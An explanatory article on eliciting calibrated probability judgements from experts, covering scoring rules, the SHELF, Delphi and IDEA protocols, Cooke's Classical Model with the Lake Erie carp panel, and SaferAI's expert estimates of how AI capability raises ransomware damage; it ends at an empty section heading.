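# Eliciting calibrated safety judgements from domain experts

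## What it means to elicit a calibrated judgement

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining specialists' judgements about something uncertain, usually as probabilities or ranges, and combining them into a single answer. Nuclear engineers, food-safety agencies, health planners and ecologists use it when a decision cannot wait for data. AI safety raises the same kind of question, such as how much a language model would help someone break into a company's network, or how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is within ten years. Few people can give an informed answer, and nobody can look the answer up. Those who elicit the judgements hope they will at least be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the events the experts give a 20% chance will happen.

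### Why safety decisions rest on expert probabilities

Experts are needed most where the harm is rare or has never happened. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses belief before the data come in, and then updates it. With plenty of data, the prior hardly matters. It matters much more in an example from Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, in which a company wants to know the probability that its new security system will fail. The company has no failures to count, because a failure would mean that a breach had already happened. A single breach would barely move the estimate, and the company would then change the system, so the old estimate would no longer describe it. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the experts' prior.

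Ten years without a disaster does little to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, even though they differ by a factor of ten. The chance of ten such years is about 90% at the higher risk and about 99% at the lower one.

AI developers can at least test their models, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, argues that benchmarks indicate whether a capability exists and are a poor measure of how likely its use is or how much harm it would do. Those also depend on attackers' motives and defenders' reactions, and analysts currently fill that gap with expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues regard this reliance as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations. That seems fair, though it is hard to see how any test before release could close the gap completely.

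Companies now also have a regulatory reason to produce risk estimates. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission will enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, using methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", but the code does not specify which methods qualify. The relevant text, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, accepts estimates expressed as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". It suggests expert panels and forecasting, among other sources of information. Signatories must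 also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and may use pooled forecasts and surveys to do so.

Jackson and colleagues find that California's SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit also don't specify a method. The European Food Safety Authority shows that a regulator can be more specific. It faced a similar shortage of evidence, and its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends three protocols.

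### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single forecast of 20% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whether or not the event happens. Assessing calibration requires many 20% forecasts and a count of how many of the events happened.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. An expert who says that a cyberattack will cost between one dollar and a trillion dollars will be right every time, but the range is too wide to be useful. A judgement also needs to be informative, which means narrow or decisive. Statisticians usually call this sharpness.

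Suppose 10 of 100 possible events happen. One forecaster knows only the overall rate and gives every event a 10% probability. A better-informed colleague gives 20 of the events a 40% probability, and 8 of them happen. The colleague gives the other 80 a 2.5% probability, and 2 of them happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated because events happened at the rates they gave, but only the colleague has told a decision-maker which events were more likely.

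The Brier score measures the difference. For each event it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all the events, and lower is better.

- Saying 10% throughout: (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09.
- Saying 40% and 2.5%: (8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.975² + 78 × 0.025²) / 100 = 0.0675.

Now suppose a forecaster sorts the events into the same two groups but says 80% and 0%. The score is 0.10, which is worse than saying 10% for every event. This forecaster is overconfident, which means giving probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for one's actual accuracy. In this example, overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of knowing which events were more likely.

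Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he wanted a measure that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a measure is now called a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Under the Brier score, an expert who believes q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the last term depends on what the expert states, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

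Some scores that look sensible reward experts for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, rather than its square, an expert who believes 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. Since most probabilities in safety work are well below a half, this score would usually push experts towards reporting no risk.

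The choice among proper scoring rules matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. The Brier score penalises errors in small probabilities only lightly. If the true risk is 1% and an expert says 0.1%, the expected Brier score gets worse by less than 1%, while the expected logarithmic score gets worse by about a quarter. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what actually happened. For catastrophic risks, a tenfold error can change the decision, which is a reason to look at more than the Brier score.

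Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, so an analyst can measure it as soon as the expert answers. Measuring calibration also requires outcomes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) quotes the standard advice to seek the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Someone studying unprecedented harms can check how sharp the experts' forecasts are but has no direct way to check whether they are calibrated.

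### What experts are asked, and how they go wrong

An expert judging whether an event will happen gives a probability. A single number can't express uncertainty about a quantity, such as the cost of an attack, so analysts usually ask for quantiles. The true value is equally likely to fall above or below the expert's median, and has a 25% chance of falling below the lower quartile and a 25% chance of exceeding the upper one. An expert who gives a median of $2 million and quartiles of $1 million and $5 million therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that the cost is between $1 million and $5 million. Over many such questions, about half of a calibrated expert's quartile ranges contain the true value. Analysts can also name a value and ask for the probability that the quantity falls below it. With either method, software can fit a full distribution to a few answers.

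Psychologists have found several ways these answers go wrong. One is anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned pulls people's estimates towards it. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Tony O'Hagan describes asking people on training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both.

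Availability is the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. People overestimate the likelihood of train crashes and underestimate that of car crashes, because train crashes make headlines and most car crashes do not. Specialists make the same mistake, since the evidence they remember best tends to be recent or from their own work.

Overconfidence is clearest when people give ranges. In some studies, intervals that people gave with 95% confidence contained the truth as little as 65% of the time. O'Hagan cautions that researchers may pick quantities with surprising values because those make interesting questions, in which case a low hit rate is partly due to the choice of questions. People also seem to have no firm sense of what 95% means. In another of O'Hagan's classroom exercises, participants judged how much time a taxi driver should allow to reach Heathrow.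 Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether they were asked for a bound they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. This was a single small group, but the result fits O'Hagan's preference for quartiles, which only require the expert to divide a range into equally likely parts.

The way a question divides up the outcomes also affects the answers, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. When O'Hagan asked about China's medals at the next summer Olympics, respondents gave fewer than 60 medals an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category and 10.4% when the form split it in two. A questionnaire that lists five routes to catastrophe could well get a higher total probability of catastrophe than one that lists two.

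### Combining several experts

Experts on a panel disagree, and a decision-maker generally wants one distribution. The simplest solution is to combine their judgements with a formula, but the result depends on which formula is used. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5%, but averaging on the log-odds scale gives about 4.8%. O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by French that no fixed formula satisfies two quite reasonable consistency conditions at once, so finding an uncontroversial formula looks hopeless. Analysts may weight all experts equally, or give more weight to those who do well on test questions whose answers the analysts already know.

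The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other before a formula combines their estimates. They give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and estimate again, for two or more rounds. The IDEA protocol is a two-round version with more open discussion. Anonymity keeps a senior figure from dominating the discussion, but it also limits the argument that might have changed someone's mind for good reasons. Delphi panels rarely meet, which also makes training harder. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi with probabilities failed. The organisers had emailed detailed instructions, but the answers made it clear that the experts had either not read or not understood them.

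Facilitated consensus centres on argument among the experts. The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, is a package of documents, templates and software that O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley for questions where hard data are sparse. The organisers recruit about four to eight experts and send them a dossier of the evidence, partly to counter availability bias. At the workshop, each expert privately writes down a lowest and highest plausible value. The facilitator then asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside that range. If they would believe the report, the range is too narrow. The experts then give their medians and quartiles, still in private, before they see one another's answers and argue about them.

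At the end, the group agrees on one distribution, which represents what a rational impartial observer would conclude after listening to the experts. Experts who still disagree can do this more easily than they could come to share a belief. As in any committee, junior members may defer, loud people may dominate, and the wish for agreement can make the result overconfident, so a great deal depends on the facilitator.

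O'Hagan, who has a stake in SHELF, concedes that no one can say which family of protocols works best. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning many genuine experts to different protocols, asking them many questions within their fields, and waiting until the true answers were known. Researchers have generally thought that impractical.

### Scarce experts and unanswerable questions

One reason is the amount of experts' time it takes. In 2014, for a British government project, O'Hagan ran a SHELF workshop on how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Five specialists spent a day on it. Training, a practice run and a review of the evidence took the morning, and work on that quantity began at 14:15.

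A risk model may need many such quantities. Ten parameters also have 45 pairwise correlations among them, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Asking experts about all 45 pairs would tire them, and Falconer and colleagues list fatigue among the things that make answers worse. Few people understand both the field in question and current AI. The shortage of experts also affects research on elicitation methods, because a realistic trial has to enrol high-level experts for complex work with unfamiliar tools, as Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prior knowledge elicitation*. These constraints explain the interest in active elicitation, which means choosing each next question, or whom to ask, by how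 informative the answer is expected to be.

The central difficulty, which even unlimited expert time would not remove, is that the target question, the one the study exists to answer, usually has no available answer. Flood modellers can compare their models with flood records, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose.

A single outcome would also be weak evidence of how well calibrated a panel is. Suppose one panel gives a disaster a 1% probability, another gives it 10%, and the true probability is 10%. Nine times out of ten, the disaster does not happen and the panel that said 1% gets the better Brier score.

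When researchers cannot check an estimate directly, they test it indirectly, using the same experts' answers to other questions, forecasts for nearer dates, and laboratory experiments that stand in for the real event. These tests support the estimate only if skill at the checkable question carries over to the uncheckable one. However closely an analyst matches the two questions, they still differ, because somebody knows, or will soon know, the answer to the checkable one.

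## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In the Classical Model, experts answer test questions along with the target questions, and analysts weight each expert by how well they did on the test questions. Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, proposed it with two colleagues in 1988. Scientists have since used it to study nuclear accidents, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat. The experts agree in advance to a method of combining their answers and then answer separately, rather than settling on an answer together as in SHELF.

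### From quantiles to weights

Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every question. Those three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the analysts have the answers to all N test questions, they count how many fell in each interval and divide by N. This gives the observed proportions s, and the mismatch between s and p is their relative information:

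I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ), summed over the four intervals.

I(s, p) is zero when the proportions match exactly and grows as they diverge. If an expert's quantiles are right, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The expert's score for "statistical accuracy", Cooke's term for calibration, is the probability that a chi-square variable would be at least as large as the observed value. This is the chance that an expert whose quantiles are right would do at least this badly through luck, so higher scores are better.

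*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) uses a simpler count as an illustration: how many true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. If the expert is well calibrated and answers ten questions, there is a 7% chance that three or more true values fall outside the ranges, a 1% chance that four or more do, and a 0.2% chance that five or more do.

The other score measures how informative the ranges are. For each question, the analysts take the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and extend it by 10% at each end. They compare the expert's distribution with a flat one over that range, using Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the fraction of the range that lies in the expert's interval k. For a percentage between 0 and 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. The information score is the average over the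 questions. Experts can raise it by narrowing their ranges without knowing anything more. In an overview for Resources for the Future, Cooke notes that experts with narrower ranges tend to be less accurate.

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, provided that accuracy reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off the weight is zero. Here are two invented experts who have each answered ten test questions:

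| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| 2N·I(s, p) | 15.0 | 0.89 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.0018 | 0.83 |
| Information | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0032 | 0.75 |
| Share of the weight | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Six of the ten true values fell outside Expert A's 90% ranges, so A is overconfident. A's answers are twice as informative as B's, but this has little effect on the experts' relative weights, which are calculated by multiplying accuracy by information. Within a panel, information usually varies by a factor of about three and accuracy by several orders of magnitude, so accuracy nearly always determines which expert gets more weight.

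To set the cut-off, analysts try each expert's accuracy score in turn. Each choice gives a different weighted average of the experts' distributions, which the analysts score on the test questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the highest product. They could instead search directly for the best-scoring weights, but according to the *Supplementary Online Material* to one of the model's applications, weights found that way generally fail to reflect how well individual experts did. The cut-off also makes the weighting a proper scoring rule, at least over a long run of questions.

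With ten questions the accuracy score is crude. The ideal number of true values below the 5% quantile is 0.5, but counts must be whole numbers, so the highest possible score is Expert B's 0.83. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, imagine a second expert who gives the same 90% ranges as B but whose medians are exactly right on four questions. Because a value equal to the median is counted in the interval below it, this expert's counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops to 0.39. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square approximation is poor with ten questions. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring finer differences. However, a small difference in score can still decide whether an expert gets any weight, because those below the cut-off get none.

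### The Lake Erie carp panel

One study of weighting experts by their answers to test questions concerned bighead and silver carp, two Asian fish that Americans introduced in the early 1970s to control algae in ponds and lakes. The fish escaped and spread through the Mississippi basin. Separating that basin from the Great Lakes would cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and whether to spend the money depends partly on what the carp would do if they got in. Nobody had data on this because the carp had not established themselves in the lakes.

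For *Use of structured expert judgment to forecast invasions*, Wittmann, Cooke and colleagues chose 11 specialists on Lake Erie or the carp, largely by publication record, and all 11 agreed to take part. The organisers offered each expert $1,000. Two or three interviewers met each expert separately in May and June 2012. A typical session lasted four hours, so the experts spent about 44 hours in total giving their answers, not counting preparation.

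The questionnaire had 84 questions, of which 20 were test questions. Most of the test questions concerned the state of Lake Erie in 2011, such as the tonnes of walleye per square kilometre or the percentage of fish in the diet of yearling white bass. Government agencies measure these quantities every year, and they published the 2011 figures after the interviews. Figures for five questions were never published, which left 15 usable test questions. A typical target question asked what the peak biomass of bighead carp would be if the species established itself in the lake.

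Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, report the scores. Nine of the 11 experts had an accuracy above 0.05, which is unusually good. These are some of the results:

| | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Expert 8 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0 |
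| Expert 9 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 0.006 | 1.47 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Expert 6 | 0.000002 | 1.38 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| All 11, equal weights | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 | |

Expert 4 received all the weight, even though Experts 8 and 9 had slightly higher products. The cut-off applies to accuracy alone, so any cut-off low enough to admit Expert 9 also admits Experts 4, 5, 8 and 11. Averaging those five gives a wider distribution with a product of only 0.36, so the procedure selected Expert 4 alone. In about a third of applications, one expert receives all the weight and the combined result is that person's opinion. The other experts still have a little influence, because their answers help set the range over which the analysts measure information.

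The choice of weights substantially changed the forecasts. Expert 4's median for the peak biomass of bighead carp was 8.9 tonnes per square kilometre, while the equally weighted panel's was 2.5. Walleye biomass was 1.42 tonnes per square kilometre in 2011. With both carp species established, Expert 4's median for walleye was 1.29 and the panel's was 0.78. For yellow perch, which was at 1.00 in 2011, Expert 4's median was a small rise to 1.16 and the panel's was a fall to 0.67. Wittmann and colleagues describe the effect on native fish as minor under both weighting schemes. That description is generous, since the panel's median for walleye was a fall of nearly half, though the panel's ranges were wide enough to include no change.

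Cooke and colleagues checked the result by leaving out one test question at a time, which made no difference to the weights. They also set the weights using between one and six of the questions and scored the outcome on the rest, repeating this for nearly 10,000 possible subsets. Performance weights still scored better than equal weights, but by a smaller margin than before.

*Forecasting the Impacts of Silver and Bighead Carp* (Zhang, Rutherford and colleagues, 2015) later used a food-web model and found large effects in only 2% of simulations. This result agrees better with Expert 4's forecasts for native fish than with the panel's medians, but it comes from simulations rather than observations of the lake, and Wittmann and Cooke are among the paper's co-authors.

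### The record across studies

The Classical Model is unusual in having data from dozens of expert panels, and a single panel would be weak evidence. In 2008, Cooke and a colleague published the data from 45 studies as the Delft database so that other researchers could test methods on real experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 studies from between 2006 and March 2015. Each of these 33 had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions.

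Colson and Cooke (2018) report that fewer than a third of the experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate on their own. Within a panel, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. Combining the experts' judgements helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of individuals in the older studies scored below 0.05, but across 74 studies only about 7% of combinations did, counting both equal and performance weights.

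Equal weights reduce overconfidence because averaging distributions that disagree produces a wide one. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. The average of the two distributions covers both, from about 0 to 11. Averaging the quantiles instead gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke regards this as a common and severe mistake. The usual objection to equal weights is that the combined ranges are too wide to be useful. Performance weights are supposed to narrow them without bringing the overconfidence back.

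Performance weights beat equal weights on the test questions in all but one of the 33 studies. This comparison favours performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to score the result. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. In a study with ten test questions, they set the weights using eight and scored the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the other two, then repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Their out-of-sample index is the ratio of the two combinations' average scores.

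Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Their score was typically 1.44 times as high. The ratio was about 2 for the Lake Erie panel but 0.44 for a study of surgical procedures. Performance weights had looked clearly better in the surgical study on the full set of questions, so a good score on the questions used to set the weights evidently does not guarantee a good score on others.

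Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. They also confirmed what Colson and Cooke call the out-of-sample penalty. On questions not used to set the weights, the average accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights still did better overall because their ranges were much more informative, by a factor of about two in the earlier set of 33 studies.

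Whether that is a good trade depends on how well accuracy can be measured, and two leftover questions measure it poorly. A combination whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will still capture both values about half the time. Colson and Cooke reply correctly that the weak test affects both methods equally, but it also pulls the two accuracy scores together while leaving the difference in information intact, so the index probably favours narrow ranges. A win for performance weights on a score that Cooke did not design would be more convincing, and there is some evidence of this kind. In an analysis of 62 studies by Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of out-of-sample predictions. Comparing medians doesn't test whether the ranges contain the truth as often as they should.

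In 2008, Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights still did better on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies in his sample, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses. One favoured performance weights, and the other, which covered 40 studies, found no significant difference.

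Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weights, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the evidence favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32, even though tails is the outcome to be predicted. Removing a head lowers the combined probability of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, the method's likelihood is about a hundredth of what it should be.

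The bias is real, though a case with two experts who are wrong in exactly opposite directions makes it look as large as possible. Holding out two questions in ten must produce a milder form of the same bias. This lowers the measured performance of performance weights, and so partly offsets the advantage they get from narrow ranges. In the carp study, Cooke and colleagues conceded that they did not know the best way to run such a test.

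The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi calculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight with at least one set, and seven of those eight received no weight with some sets and all of it with others. Cooke and his colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but does not validate the weights from any one study, which is all a decision-maker has.

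### Whether skill carries over to the targets

All of these comparisons compare some test questions with others. Analysts can rarely score answers to the target questions, except in subjects like economic indicators, where the true values are soon known.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit, because it is so hard to construct a valid measure of how much an expert knows about the subject. The accuracy score instead measures how well experts judge their own uncertainty. Someone who knows little about fish, but is aware of it, can score well by giving suitably wide ranges, while a leading authority whose ranges are too narrow gets no weight. Supporters of the model mostly see this as a virtue, since they want experts with that skill. It is less attractive if an hour's training could have taught the panel's best-informed member to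 give wider ranges.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether differences between experts are just noise by shuffling the answers within each panel. For each test question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, which removed any lasting difference between people. They did this 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimated that luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

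This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of test questions. It doesn't show that the difference lasts, because an expert who was tired all afternoon would also stand out from the shuffled versions. It also doesn't show that the difference extends to the target questions, since the test doesn't use them.

Experts' skill at such judgements is probably fairly specific to the type of question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. They conclude that test questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, and preferably cover the same subject and concern the future. When such questions aren't available, the best substitute is often a question about a closely related case. For example, in a study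 of how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had not previously infected, the analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and a different parasite in the same oyster.

By this standard the Lake Erie test questions were mixed. An expert could estimate the 2011 walleye stock from two decades of annual figures, which the organisers supplied. Many of the experts also used the historical range to estimate the walleye stock after a carp invasion, which is reasonable but works only if the carp don't push the stock outside that range. The study was meant to find out whether they would. No comparable record existed for the carp.

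Expert 4's information scores are also somewhat concerning, averaging 0.86 on the test questions and 3.8 over the whole questionnaire. Part of that rise may come from the experts disagreeing more about the targets, which widens the range against which analysts measure information. But Expert 4 earned full weight with relatively wide ranges, and analysts then applied that weight to much narrower ones, whose accuracy nobody had tested. Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on performance carrying over from the test questions to the targets. This assumption is harder to defend when the targets are further in the future. Among forecasters of catastrophic risk, accuracy on short-run questions has so far not been linked to any one view of the long-run danger.

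### How many test questions, and what they cost

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions, regardless of the number of targets. With so few questions, luck can greatly affect an expert's score. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer questions out of ten, and so will often look as good as Expert B. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 test questions for a study with up to 35 targets and a workshop of a day or more, though they say they base this on experience, not research on fatigue.

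The carp study gave some support to using fewer test questions, since weights based on just one or two already tended to beat equal weights. But this result was an average over many possible choices of question, and an analyst makes only one choice. Colson and Cooke found that experts' weights fluctuated a lot until about 70% of a study's questions were used to set them. Across their 33 studies, neither more test questions nor more experts was associated with better out-of-sample results. The accuracy of the panel's best expert mattered most. Weighting cannot do much for a panel in which nobody is good at judging uncertainty.

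Good test questions are hard to write. A question whose answer experts can look up or remember does not test their judgement. The ideal question asks about an unpublished measurement, either already made or about to be made, that is close enough to the targets for the same reasoning to apply. One study of food-borne illness asked its experts how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200 with either kind of weights.

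Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi say the two main obstacles to the method are the time this work takes and the difficulty of finding analysts comfortable enough with the statistics to explain them to the experts and the client. They think much of the effort is worthwhile anyway, because an analyst who has to find measurable test questions also has to work out exactly what the targets mean.

The test questions also take experts' time and reduce the number available for the panel. In the carp study, they made up nearly a quarter of each four-hour session, and a quarter of the questions were wasted because the figures did not appear. Hanea and Nane recommend having one or two specialists help write and try out the questions, but those specialists cannot then join the panel because they have seen the answers.

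## Cybersecurity experts estimate what AI adds to a ransomware attack

AI companies often publish how many hacking exercises a new model can solve, but such a score doesn't show how much more damage criminals would do if they had the model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate this extra damage. SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, led the study. The team had no known answers to score the experts against, so it weighted them equally.

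### Breaking an attack into factors

SaferAI wrote nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and put one of them to human experts. (For the other eight it used simulated experts built from a language model.) In the human panel's scenario, a criminal group breaks into a small company's network, steals and encrypts its data, and demands money. The expected damage per year is a product of four factors:

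number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected damage is then $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 30%, the expected damage would almost triple, to about $143 million.

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step. SaferAI started from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that lists 14 goals an attacker may pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. It kept the goals that an attacker must achieve for the attack to succeed, and asked the experts how likely the attackers were to achieve each one, given that they had achieved the one before. Small gains add up here too. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from 80% to 85%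 raises the overall chance from 33% to 44%.

This treats every step as a complete success or a complete failure. It is also demanding for the experts, because attackers may need to repeat an action several times in one attack, and the expert has to give a single probability covering all the repetitions. SaferAI concedes that this may have made the estimates worse.

The baseline for each factor came from past incidents and industry reports, mostly from before criminals made much use of AI. The experts then estimated the same factors for AI at five levels of ability, each represented by a task from a benchmark. They were asked to assume that the AI at each level could solve that task and all the easier ones. Some of the tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. Others came from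 BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. BountyBench has no good measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a specialist to check some of the order.

Because the estimates are tied to tasks, they can still be used when a new model comes out. An analyst can find the hardest task that the new model solves and look up the corresponding risk. This is less clear-cut when a model solves a hard task but fails an easier one, which does happen. The best results SaferAI used in its final simulations, in October 2025, were 55% of the Cybench tasks solved and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks.

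To turn these answers into a yearly total, software first fits a distribution to each one. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the rest. In the human panel's results, the average total was higher than the upper quartile, so a minority of very high draws raised the average substantially.

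Each of the two rounds required 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason. SaferAI describes the commitment as weeks or months of work in the experts' own time. It approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. This was a convenience sample, and people willing to do that much work may not be typical of the field.

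To shorten the task, SaferAI did not ask about steps with a baseline chance of success of 85% or more. The chance of success at such a step can rise by a factor of at most 1.18, so omitting one has little effect on the overall estimate, but omitting three could leave out an increase of up to 63% in the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

### The four-step question

The panel followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study the question and answer it on their own, discuss the answers as a group, and then privately revise their own. Analysts combine the final answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. SaferAI's experts gave both sets of estimates in their own time, and superforecasters led an online workshop between the two rounds.

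For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the range contains the true value. In the more common three-point question, the analyst fixes the confidence in advance, say at 80%, and the expert gives a range to match. People are not good at this. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right, and 50% ranges were too wide. The four-step question lets experts choose a range that seems natural before judging how much they trust it.

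*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies that tested the format. In the first two, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health specialists predicted rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs-Bridge and colleagues considered this much better than in earlier research, but nearly a third of the true values still fell outside ranges that should have missed only a fifth.

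The second and third studies suggest that the four-step question reduces overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations compared with the three-point one. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing. The expert has to give only one extra number, which seems a good enough reason to use the four-step question, but using it is weak evidence that any particular panel's ranges are wide enough.

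When experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are no longer comparable. In *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia*, experts estimated quantities such as the number of boats arriving from Indonesia and the number of dogs on each boat, and the analysts converted all the ranges to 80% confidence. The simplest conversion stretches both sides of the range in proportion to the increase in confidence. If an expert's best guess is 40 and they are 60% sure of a range from 30 to 60, the 80% range runs from about 27 to 67. This is only approximate. If the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, the range should widen by about half, but this conversion widens it by only a third. SaferAI instead fitted its distributions to the ranges and confidence levels that the experts gave.

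In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole procedure on questions whose answers became known later. They assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups and remotely collected their forecasts of 14 future events there. A group's pooled judgement was almost always better than those of its individual members, and the discussion round improved both. This is good evidence for the procedure, but the participants were forecasting things that someone was about to measure, while SaferAI's experts had to imagine criminals using an AI that did not yet exist.

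### What discussion adds and what it risks

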